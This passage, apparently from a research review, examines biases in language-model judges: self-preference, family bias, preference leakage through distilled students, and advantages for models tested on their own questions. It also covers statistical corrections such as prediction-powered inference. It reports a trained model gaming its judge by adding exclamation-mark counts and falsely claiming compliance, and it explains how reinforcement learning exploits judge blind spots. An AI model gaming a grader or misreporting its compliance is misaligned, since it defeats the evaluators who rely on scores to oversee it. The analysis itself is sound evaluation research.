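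Another IFEval study found no detectable bias. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that had failed an instruction and, for each, an edit that the IFEval program confirmed would fix the failure. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family each decided whether to accept the edit. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. Self-preference would have made the difference positive, but it was −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7.

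This weakens the case for a general reluctance to admit mistakes, but it doesn't contradict the results on marking, because accepting a correction is easier than noticing a fault without help. The design also did not separate authorship from strictness. Rejection rates for the authoring models stayed between 14% and 18% in all four families, while those for the other models ranged from 9% to 44%. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, which is more than twice the average gap in marking.

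### Why a judge might favour its own text

A judge can favour its own responses without being told which they are. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, self-preference fell by about 8%. Hiding names therefore does almost nothing to prevent the bias. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it either, since the average bias was 1.26 places without them and 1.22 with them.

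One possible cause is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave each piece of text from their own model family about twice the probability, on average, that they gave to text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the statistical effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias, because more predictable text may also be better.

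When Pombal and colleagues compared only the responses most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but on IFEval it was 0.94, which means no self-preference. Familiarity could therefore explain the bias in instruction following but not in code. This check covered only the nine judges whose internal probabilities the researchers could read.

Style is another possible cause of self-preference. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' responses in the same style, and the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But Llama chose its own response about as often as before, in 49.8% of pairs compared with 49.5%. The score fell because the outside models chose Llama's response in 42.6% of pairs, up from 30.8%. In this case, rewriting seems to have narrowed the difference in quality, so the result is weak evidence on whether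 style causes self-preference.

### Bias towards relatives

The evidence suggests that developers would not avoid self-preference by using a different model from the same family as the judge. On IFEval, all 12 judges in Pombal and colleagues' study passed failed outputs from models in their own family more often than failed outputs from unrelated models. The ratios ranged from 1.03 to 1.50, although most were not statistically significant.

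A judge's bias towards its own model family is easily confused with the quality of that family's responses. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families compare responses from every pair of families, with no judge marking its own work. Simply comparing how often each judge supported its own family with how often it supported the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi a bias of about zero. But Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst, so differences in quality inflated Qwen's figure and hid Yi's bias.

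The researchers instead compared different judges on the same family's responses:

| Family of the response | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(Some differences reflect rounding.)

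Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's responses, by an average of 6.7 points. The bias remained when the researchers accounted for human judgements of quality, though the two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. The judge models are also old and unreliable. They changed their choice in 55% of cases when the two responses were swapped, so response order was a bigger problem than family bias.

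Family bias could also have affected AdvancedIF's original results, in which o3-mini graded the top scorer, GPT-5, which is also an OpenAI model. No one has published how often o3-mini passes GPT-5 responses that should fail, so the size of any advantage is unknown, and GPT-5 may well have deserved first place. A judge can also favour another company's model if that model was trained on the judge's outputs.

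### Marking formats and panels

Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges picked the better of two responses than when they marked responses against criteria. They suggest that a judge recognises its own response more easily when it appears next to another model's. They left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of this comparison because of the cost.

Judging outputs against criteria also limits the effect of self-preference. When GPT-5 overrated its own outputs against another model's on IFEval, 97% of the errors turned a loss into a tie, usually because it had missed a failure, and only 3% turned a loss into a win.

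Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they marked one criterion at a time than when they marked the whole list together. But marking criteria separately is more accurate, as the work on contested verdicts showed, and having fewer errors overall is probably worth a slight increase in bias. For judges that compare whole responses, however, Yang and colleagues report that comparing one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, cut self-preference by an average of 31.5%.

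A panel of judges is the most common remedy. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families. On LiveCodeBench, the vote reduced GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4.2. On IFEval, it reduced the ratio from 1.47 to 1.10, but this change could be due to chance because there were only 32 failures to mark.

A panel of judges reduces bias by more than the ratio of error rates suggests. Suppose five judges each wrongly pass 20% of a model's failures, independently of one another. A majority vote will wrongly pass 5.8%. If one of the five is the model itself and passes 30% of its own failures, the majority will wrongly pass 7.3%. The ratio of the model's error rate to that of another judge is 1.5, and the ratio between the two panels is still 1.27. But the bias, measured as the difference in error rates, falls from 10 percentage points to 1.5, because the panel makes fewer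 mistakes of every kind.

Real judges' mistakes are correlated, so real panels work less well than this. On the few IFEval criteria that every model failed, the five judges agreed with one another more often than they would by chance. The correct verdict was always "fail", so the extra agreement came from shared errors, which voting cannot correct.

It is less clear which judges belong on a panel. Pombal and colleagues conclude that choosing accurate judges reduces bias more than choosing judges from different model families. But their analysis predicts the members' average ratio when they mark alone, not the panel's ratio, and the more accurate groups had higher averages, so it doesn't show which panels are fairest. They also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagree reduced self-preference. That would make a test fairer but could remove the criteria that require the most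 interpretation, such as whether the leisure-centre email is grovelling.

The simplest remedy is to have only unrelated judges mark each model. This is easy when a buyer is comparing two models, but a public leaderboard includes models from every major developer, so no single judge is unrelated to all of them. A leaderboard that uses different judges for different models must first correct for how strict each judge is, because the 12-point spread between judges in *RubricEval* would outweigh the point or two that self-preference typically adds.

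## When related models write the data and grade it

Even a judge from another company may be related to the model it grades. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a larger model's responses. The student picks up some of the larger model's habits, and a judge with the same habits may reward them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*. A model can also gain an advantage if it wrote the questions it has to answer.

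### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is an inflated score for a student whose training data came from a model related to the judge. Li and colleagues define three ways in which the judge and the data's author can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer trained the other model further or trained a new model on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

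In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions with no instruction training, because that training might have included another model's outputs. The resulting student models answered general requests from two tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For each pair of students, the two models that had written their training data judged which response was better.

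The leakage score for students i and j is:

Leakage score = ½ [(wᵢᵢ − aᵢ)/aᵢ + (wⱼⱼ − aⱼ)/aⱼ]

Here wᵢᵢ is student i's win rate when the judge is the model that wrote its training data, and aᵢ is the average of its win rates from the two judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 36.8% with Gemini. The first win rate is 19.9% higher than their average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so its win rate with Gemini is 16.9% higher than its average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score nearly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here.

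Both judges compare the same responses, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a high score by itself. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. The next table shows the scores averaged over the two tests and includes a later experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Judges and data authors | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
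| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The three highest scores all involve Gemini, so much of the measured leakage may come from one unusually partial judge. This is supported by a small check in which three people compared the students' responses to 100 questions. Relative to the human verdicts, Gemini's favoured its own students the most and Llama's the least. The exact scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Changing it raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

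Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and author, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between the judge and the data's author | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
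| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance experiments, the first student wrote the training data for a second one, and the bias was almost as large as before. A developer's model could therefore pick up a judge's habits from a public dataset without the developer knowing that the judge's outputs had shaped it. The low score for the older series is harder to interpret because the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a weak judge that often chooses at random will produce a small gap whatever it prefers.

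The researchers also replaced part of the training data with human-written responses or responses from a mixture of other models. Leakage rose as the related model's share increased from 10% to 70%, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

The training method mattered more. Leakage averaged 23.6% when students imitated a model's responses, but only 5.2% when they learned from its choices between two responses written by other models. Putting four sample responses in the prompt, without any training, produced no leakage.

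### Judges that cannot recognise their students

Models can often recognise their own text, which might explain self-preference, but they are poor at recognising their students' text. When shown one response from its own student and one from another student, GPT-4o correctly picked its own student's response 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Guessing would give 50%. Llama's score is so far below this that it may have distinguished the two responses but attributed them to the wrong students.

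The responses do differ, however. A small classifier trained by Li and colleagues identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge can apparently be influenced by features whose source it can't identify, so asking a judge whether it recognises a response is not a useful test for leakage.

Style and format seem to account for part of the preference. The researchers had a Qwen model rewrite the responses, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. Removing style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, removing either one reduced the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Changing only the wording hardly affected that pair's score, which suggests that rewriting alone does not remove the bias.

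Telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not help. On pairs of responses that people had already judged, a measure of how much its errors favoured one side went from 17.8 to 18.3 when the prompt warned against bias. Correcting its verdicts with a separate set of human-labelled examples reduced the measure to 7.3. The paper's appendix describes the pairs as comparing GPT-4's own responses with those of its student models. If so, the measure captures self-preference more than leakage.

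The evidence from public leaderboards is weak. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, where people vote. Vicuna's developers had trained it on outputs from GPT models. But the ranks of three related models on a list of about 40 could easily differ by a place between the two leaderboards for other reasons.

Leakage is probably smaller in instruction-following tests than these scores suggest. Li and colleagues had judges choose between whole responses, a format that produces more self-preference than marking against criteria. Leakage was also lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. In the leisure-centre example, a familiar style could influence a judge's verdict on whether the email grovels, but it should matter much less when the judge checks whether the email says the gym stays open.

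### Models tested on their own questions

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, made an early attempt to measure whether a model does better on a test it wrote. Six models each generated versions of six datasets, covering tasks such as finding names in a text and identifying what a customer wants. Every model then took every test. The researchers calculated a bias factor:

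Bias factor = (model's score − average score) on its own test − the average of the same difference on the other models' tests

If a model beats the average by 10 points on its own test and by 4 points on the others, its bias factor is 0.06. Subtracting the average matters because some models write easier tests than others.

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that only small models favour their own data, but their figures don't support this. The average bias factor they give for Llama 3 70B, −0.095, is the sum of its six results. The correct average is −0.016, which is higher than the smaller Llama's. GPT-4o's bias factor was also higher than GPT-4o mini's. Only the two Mixtral models fit the claim, and more than half of the smaller one's total came from a single dataset. The average over all six models was about 0.01, or one percentage point.

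In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect and traced its causes. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own test, by 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. A model that matched the average on a human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on its own.

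Most of this advantage came from wrong answers in the key. A model often makes the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test, so its wrong answer is scored as correct. To isolate this effect, Yuan and colleagues kept the human-written questions and replaced only the answers. They estimate that errors in the key account for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of subject matter and the style of the questions also contributed. The three effects add up to more than the total bias, which means they overlap and the percentages are approximate.

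In an instruction-following test, the rubric serves as the answer key. Suppose a model writes the rubric for the leisure-centre email and fails to identify promising a refund as a mistake. The same model may well promise a refund when it writes the email, and its rubric will not penalise the promise. This could happen even with a human-written prompt and an unrelated judge. The effect should be weaker for explicit instructions, which a model can copy into the rubric almost word for word.

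Pooling questions from several models reduces the bias. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it fell to 0.031 when three models wrote the questions and to 0.008 when seven did. The bias falls mostly because a model that wrote a seventh of the questions has an advantage on only that seventh. A model that wrote none of them still has a slight disadvantage.

Later results are mixed, partly because a model's own questions may be harder. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a test of judges that assess AI agents, three judges marked records of agents' work, including some they had generated themselves. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own records, while the other two were 0.6 and 15.7 points less accurate. These gaps mostly reflected how difficult each model's records were for all judges. *BenchBench* (2026) also found that models do not consistently do better on questions from their own family, and warns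 that differences in question difficulty may affect this comparison.

Rankings avoid this problem because every model faces the same questions. *RankJudge* (2026), a test of how well judges compare conversations, generated its material once with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Opus 4.7, then ranked 21 judges on each version. It found bias only for the model that had written the conversations, and the other judges' positions barely changed. So a generated test can be fair to most models but still be misleading about the model that wrote it.

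### Separating the author from the judge

When one model writes a test and also marks it, either role could inflate its score. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tried to measure the two effects separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from four languages with relatively little online text, including Bemba and Aymara. In one condition, the models wrote the source texts and a separate scoring program marked the translations. In another, people wrote the texts and the models marked the translations. In a third, each model did both jobs.

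The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests. With only three models, the ranks run from 1 to 3.

| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Judged the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Did both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

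When the models both wrote the texts and judged, each ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Doing both did produce significantly more bias than writing alone, but hardly more than judging alone, and for two of the three models it produced less than judging alone. Judging therefore seems to have contributed more than writing, though the comparison is rough because the conditions used different texts.

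The effect of writing came partly from repetitive text. Gemini, for example, got stuck repeating phrases in 22.3% of its Bemba and Aymara texts, and it translated these passages more sensibly than the other models did. Choosing the most varied quarter of each model's texts, instead of a random quarter, reduced the average effect of writing from 0.17 places to 0.11. The same selection made little difference when the models also judged.

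Models write much more varied English, so the bias should be smaller in English tests. Xu and colleagues checked this with open-ended chat prompts, the part of their study closest to instruction following. When the models wrote English prompts and judged the responses, they gained only 0.07 places on average. GPT-4.1 gained more, 0.2 places, but about half of that was not favouritism. Its test also ranked the other two models about 0.1 places higher than the remaining tests did, probably because it gave more ties.

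*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used a search-engine test with both human-written and model-generated queries, and with results judged by both humans and GPT-4. On NDCG, a measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1, using GPT-4 as the judge raised scores by about 0.21 for systems that used no GPT or T5 model. Systems based on GPT models gained 0.018 more, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second measure, their extra gain was 0.032 and statistically significant, but systems that combined GPT with T5 gained less than systems that used neither. GPT-4's general leniency was therefore a much bigger problem than favouritism towards GPT-based systems.

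Systems also scored higher on GPT-4's queries than on human-written ones, consistent with the finding that generated questions tend to be easier for every model. The researchers' regression did not test whether GPT-based systems gained more from GPT-4's queries than other systems did, and there were only 18 such queries, so the study is better evidence about models as judges than about models as query writers.

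### What a separate final judge protects against

All of these biases could have affected the training experiment in AdvancedIF. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and rewards make the successful ones more likely. One modified copy of Maverick wrote the rubrics for this training and another judged the responses. If the same copies had also written the rubrics and judged the responses for the final test, the reported gain would be very weak evidence that the model had improved.

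For example, suppose a model fully satisfies half of its prompts both before and after training. The training judge initially passes 10% of the failures by mistake, so the model scores 55%. Training then shifts the model's failures toward ones the judge overlooks, and the judge passes 25% of them. The score rises 7.5 points to 62.5%, although the model has not improved. For comparison, He et al. reported a gain of 6.7 points on AdvancedIF.

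They guarded against this by using OpenAI's o3-mini for the final verdicts and expert-written rubrics for the test. In the example, if none of the new tricks worked on the final judge, the test would show no gain. The human-written rubrics protect against a different error, because the model could still lose points in the final test over a requirement that the rubric generator regularly missed.

The protection is incomplete if the two judges share weaknesses. If a third of the new tricks also fooled the final judge, that judge would pass 15% of the failures, and the measured gain would be 2.5 points. He and colleagues gave the training judge and the final judge the same prompt, which presents the whole rubric at once. Any mistakes this format encourages could therefore affect both judges.

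Some tricks might also work on judges from any company. In one published example, a user wants a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks. A model trained against the unmodified Maverick judge added a running count of its exclamation marks, then rewrote the invitation several times, saying each time that it met the limit. A model trained against the improved judge wrote a clean invitation, which He and colleagues present as the better result although it contains ten exclamation marks. The improved judge discouraged the trick but did not ensure that the model followed the instruction. A short program would have caught the error.

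Judges from different companies may share habits because their developers train them on much of the same public text, which increasingly includes other models' outputs. The near-zero leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 is consistent with this. If both models favored the same style and passed it on to their student models, that style wouldn't lead either judge to favor its own students. The score would also be near zero if neither judge were biased, so it doesn't show whether they share habits. The leading judges that Peng and colleagues compared mostly made different mistakes, but nobody has published the same comparison for Maverick and o3-mini.

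A constant bias would do less harm here than in a ranking of different companies' models. If o3-mini had always favored Llama's style, it would have inflated Maverick's scores both before and after training, and most of the error would cancel out. Only a bias that grew during training could create a false gain. Li and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring on this point, since student models that learned from a model's choices showed much less leakage than those that imitated its responses. But reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to exploit a judge's weaknesses than their method did.

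In AdvancedIF's conversations, experts wrote the user's messages, but an unnamed model wrote the earlier replies. A related model might continue these conversations more easily because the replies are already in its own style. This, too, would affect a comparison between companies' models more than a comparison of one model before and after training.

The other benchmarks in the experiment do little to rule out shared errors. o3-mini also judged MultiChallenge, and two more OpenAI models judged Arena-Hard. Maverick's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 84.8% to 88.8% on one version and from 30.9% to 31.7% on another. IFEval was the only test without a model judge, but Maverick's score on it was already too high to rise much.

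He and colleagues could check the gain by having judges from two or three other companies mark the responses from before and after training. Each judge would give about 25,000 verdicts, at a cost of around $23 at the price paid for *JHealthBench-L*, or more because the conversations are long. A gain that appeared with every judge would be more convincing, although it could still include errors that the judges share. IFBench would avoid those shared errors because a program marks it, but it covers only instructions that code can check.

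## How many human verdicts a judge can replace

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, so finding every error requires comparing a judge with people, and even that works only where the people are right. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human verdicts to correct a large number of judge verdicts. It removes the judge's average bias whatever the cause, including self-preference and preference leakage. The number of human verdicts it saves depends mainly on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones.

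### Correcting the judge's average

A judge's scores can need correction even when it agrees with people on most verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with people on 95% of verdicts can still score a model up to 5 points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions on two models, it can hide a real difference of 10 points between them.

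To correct the score, people mark a random sample of the responses. Let j be the judge's verdict on a response and h the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then:

Corrected score = (1/N) Σ jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hₖ − jₖ)

The first sum covers N responses that only the judge marked, and the second covers n responses that both people and the judge marked. For example, suppose the judge passes 85% of a large set of responses. On 200 other responses from the same test, people pass 80% and the judge passes 86%. The human pass rate is 6 points lower than the judge's on those 200, so the corrected score is 85 − 6 = 79%.

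The first average estimates the judge's true pass rate, E[j], and the second estimates E[h] − E[j], so their sum estimates E[h], the human pass rate, however lenient or erratic the judge is. This requires a random sample and the same judge, with the same instructions, on both sets. Each tested model also needs its own human sample, because a judge's bias can differ from model to model. At 200 human verdicts each, the 19 models on Scale AI's old leaderboard would need 3,800.

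The variance of the corrected score is:

Variance = Var(j)/N + Var(h − j)/n

Judge verdicts are cheap, so N can be large and the first term small. But if the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with the human ones, h − j varies more than h does, and the second term makes the corrected score less precise than the human average alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when Var(j) is more than twice the covariance of h and j. For a judge that passes about as many responses as people do, that means a correlation below 0.5.

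*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

Tuned score = H + λ(J₁ − J₂)

H is the average human verdict on the sample, J₁ is the judge's average on the large set, and J₂ is its average on the sample. In the example, the judge passed 86% of the sample and 85% of the large set, which suggests the sample was slightly easier. At λ = 1 the human average of 80% drops to 79%, and at λ = 0 it stays at 80%. The score is unbiased for any fixed λ.

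With unlimited judge verdicts, J₁ has no sampling error, and the variance becomes:

Variance = [Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, j) + λ² Var(j)] / n

The variance is lowest at λ = Cov(h, j)/Var(j), where it equals Var(h)(1 − r²)/n, with r the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The human average alone has a variance of Var(h)/n, so with the judge, each human verdict is worth as much as 1/(1 − r²) human verdicts without it.

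### What 200 human verdicts are worth

The table applies this factor to 200 human verdicts. The margins of error are for a model with a pass rate of 80%. Without a judge, the margin would be 5.5 points.

| Correlation r | Saving factor | 200 verdicts are worth | Verdicts needed to match 200 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 | 150 | 4.8 points |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 392 | 102 | 4.0 points |
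| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,053 | 38 | 2.4 points |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the same result as a rule of thumb that the human sample can shrink by a fraction of about r².

A real test has a limited number of prompts for the judge to mark, so r²/(1 + n/N) replaces r² in the factor. Suppose people marked 200 of AdvancedIF's 1,645 responses and the judge marked them all. At the three correlations, the estimate of how the model would do on new prompts of the same kind would be as precise as one from 256, 351 or 693 human verdicts alone.

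The 200 verdicts should also come from 200 different prompts, because criteria for the same response tend to fail together. Having people mark a whole rubric for each response saves reading time, but each verdict then adds less information. If verdicts on the same response have a correlation of 0.2, 20 responses with 10 criteria each provide only about as much information as 71 independent verdicts.

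### The correlation to expect

Raw agreement is a poor guide to r, because much of it can be due to chance. The AdvancedIF results from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r for instruction following. o3-mini matched the experts on 86.4% of criteria, with an F1 score of 0.633 on the failed ones. If it failed about as many criteria as the experts did, r was about 0.55, and 200 human verdicts combined with the judge's would be about as informative as 286 human verdicts alone. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives an r of about 0.61 and the equivalent of about 317 human verdicts. The gain may be smaller for whole responses. If o3-mini's prompt-level F1 of 0.706 describes its overall pass-or-fail verdicts, r was about 0.41, and the judge would increase the effective number of human verdicts by a factor of only 1.2.

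The most favourable figure comes from *RubricEval*, whose reference verdicts matched human ones with a kappa of 0.70. If both sides pass the same share, kappa equals the correlation r, and an r of 0.70 would nearly double the value of each human verdict. However, producing the reference verdicts took six models and several rounds of marking.

Disagreement among people also limits the saving. If people's errors are independent, r² cannot exceed the kappa between two of them, because no judge can predict one person's random mistakes. The physicians who marked HealthBench had a kappa of about 0.38, which would cap the factor at 1.6. For the simple instruction-following criteria in *MCJudgeBench*, with a kappa of 0.88, the cap would be about 8, so the saving there depends mainly on the judge's own accuracy.

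A panel of judges may not raise the correlation much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. At medium and high reasoning effort, the median verdict repeated all 84 confident errors made by Jev, a different type of judge.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction of this kind could save when the tested model is at least as good as the judge. They assume that verdicts are pass or fail, that people mark a random sample, and that the method uses only the verdicts and not the content of the prompts. The argument has three steps:

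1. Under these assumptions, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the tuned score. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. The saving factor therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − r²).
2. Suppose the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. The judge then makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. Checking every possible mix of mistakes shows that r² is at most 0.5.
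3. The factor is therefore at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human verdicts.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a model fails 10 of 100 prompts and the judge grades 10 of the 100 responses incorrectly.

| The judge's 10 mistakes | r² | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| It fails 10 good responses | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| It fails 5 good responses and passes 5 bad ones | 0.20 | 1.25 |
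| It passes all 10 bad responses | – | 1.00 |

In the best case, the judge fails 20 responses, and half are false alarms that only people can identify. The factor approaches 2 as failures become rarer. In the worst case, the judge passes everything, so its verdicts contain no information even though 90% are right.

The limit held up well in the experiments. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two responses to general requests, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test for which the researchers used the judge's own answers as the key, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Having Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of definite answers increased the saving, but the factor stayed below two when that model judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

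### Whether a rubric loosens the limit

Dorner and colleagues apply their limit to tasks in which judging is about as hard as doing, and say larger savings are possible where judging is much easier. A human-written rubric should make judging easier. To mark criterion 1 in the leisure-centre example, the judge only has to look for the dates in the subject line, without writing the email or working out what the manager wanted.

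Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one when the judge has an answer key. In *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), three judges that had the reference answers agreed with people on 98–99% of 100 sampled items, although the paper's own model got fewer than a third of its problems completely right. But a criterion such as "apologetic, but don't grovel" has no reference answer, and a rubric for open-ended writing can include many such criteria.

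The theorem compares only the judge's accuracy and the model's score, so a judge can meet its conditions even when judging is easy. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version for better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model has failures, with ε no greater than 1, the limit is 2/ε. On AdvancedIF's expert-marked criteria, the F1 and accuracy figures imply that the responses failed about 18.5% of criteria, while o3-mini was wrong on about 13.6%. That makes ε about 0.74 and the limit 2.7. The rubric raised the limit, but the estimated saving of 1.4 was well below even the original limit of 2.

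The stricter limit also applies again as models improve. A judge whose error rate stayed the same would make almost three times as many mistakes as a model that meets 95% of its criteria. To stay above the factor of two, a judge has to improve at least as fast as the models it grades.

All-or-nothing scoring raises the limit because models fail more often under it. Suppose a model fully satisfies half of its prompts and the judge's overall verdict is right 85% of the time. The limit is then 6.7. But if the judge's mistakes are split evenly between false passes and false failures, r is 0.7 and the actual factor is only 1.96.

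### Measured savings

The savings in practice have mostly been small. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) applied the tuned correction to human preferences between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Human verdicts saved, Chatbot Arena | Human verdicts saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
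| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-8B, trained further on human preferences | 24.8% | 12.6% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, an evaluator would need about 176 human verdicts instead of 200. Further training helped the small Skywork model, even though the researchers always left the model under test out of its training data. But this training requires earlier human verdicts, which the owner of a new test won't have. The researchers also estimated λ from the same human verdicts they were correcting. This slightly biases the result in theory, but the error was negligible in their tests.

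GPT-4's saving on MT-Bench looks low compared with the factors of nearly two that Dorner and colleagues found for some models on the same benchmark, but the two teams prepared the data differently. Dorner and colleagues discarded ties, took the experts' majority vote and pooled each model's contests with all its opponents. Pooling raises the correlation between human and judge verdicts, because both favour a model when its opponent is weak. Zhou and colleagues kept ties and treated each pair of models separately, which is closer to the problem of choosing between two similar models.

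When comparing two models, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their judge scores on each prompt. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives this result and tests it on six translation datasets. The uncorrected 95% confidence intervals from one model-based metric contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correction raised this to about 95%, with narrower intervals than human scores alone gave.

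Gao and colleagues also found that people should score both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs raised the variance of the corrected comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. In simulations with few human scores, the usual significance test gave too many false positives. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the observed differences, was more reliable.

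Another approach estimates how often the judge passes bad responses and fails good ones, then uses those error rates to correct its overall pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this measurement-error approach with prediction-powered inference, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into its estimate. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good responses, 30% of bad ones and 85% overall. The true share of good responses is then (85 − 30)/(95 − 30), or 84.6%. If the judge is more lenient to a related model and passes 40% of its bad responses, the same 85% pass rate means that 81.8% of the responses are good. Error rates measured on one model can therefore give the wrong correction for another.

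No published study appears to have measured how many human verdicts such a correction saves on an instruction-following rubric. The closest data come from *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which tests estimates from noisy judges on general requests like those in MT-Bench and on the pairs in LLMBar. Both involve choosing between whole responses. In the LLMBar test, one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a readable verdict on only 54% of items. Discarding the rest could bias a score if those items were harder. Counting every unreadable verdict as a fail, in both the large set and the human sample, would avoid this.

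### Choosing which responses people mark

A judge can also help decide which responses people should mark. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared several sampling plans on collections that people had already marked in full. They hid the human verdicts, revealed only those each plan required, and compared the resulting estimate with the full human average.

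The simplest plan is to divide the responses into ten groups by the judge's score and have people mark the same share of each group. The estimate is the average human verdict, weighted by group size. The judge's scores are used only to form the groups, which keeps the sample from containing too many easy or difficult responses by chance. The scores aren't included in the average, so they can't bias it.

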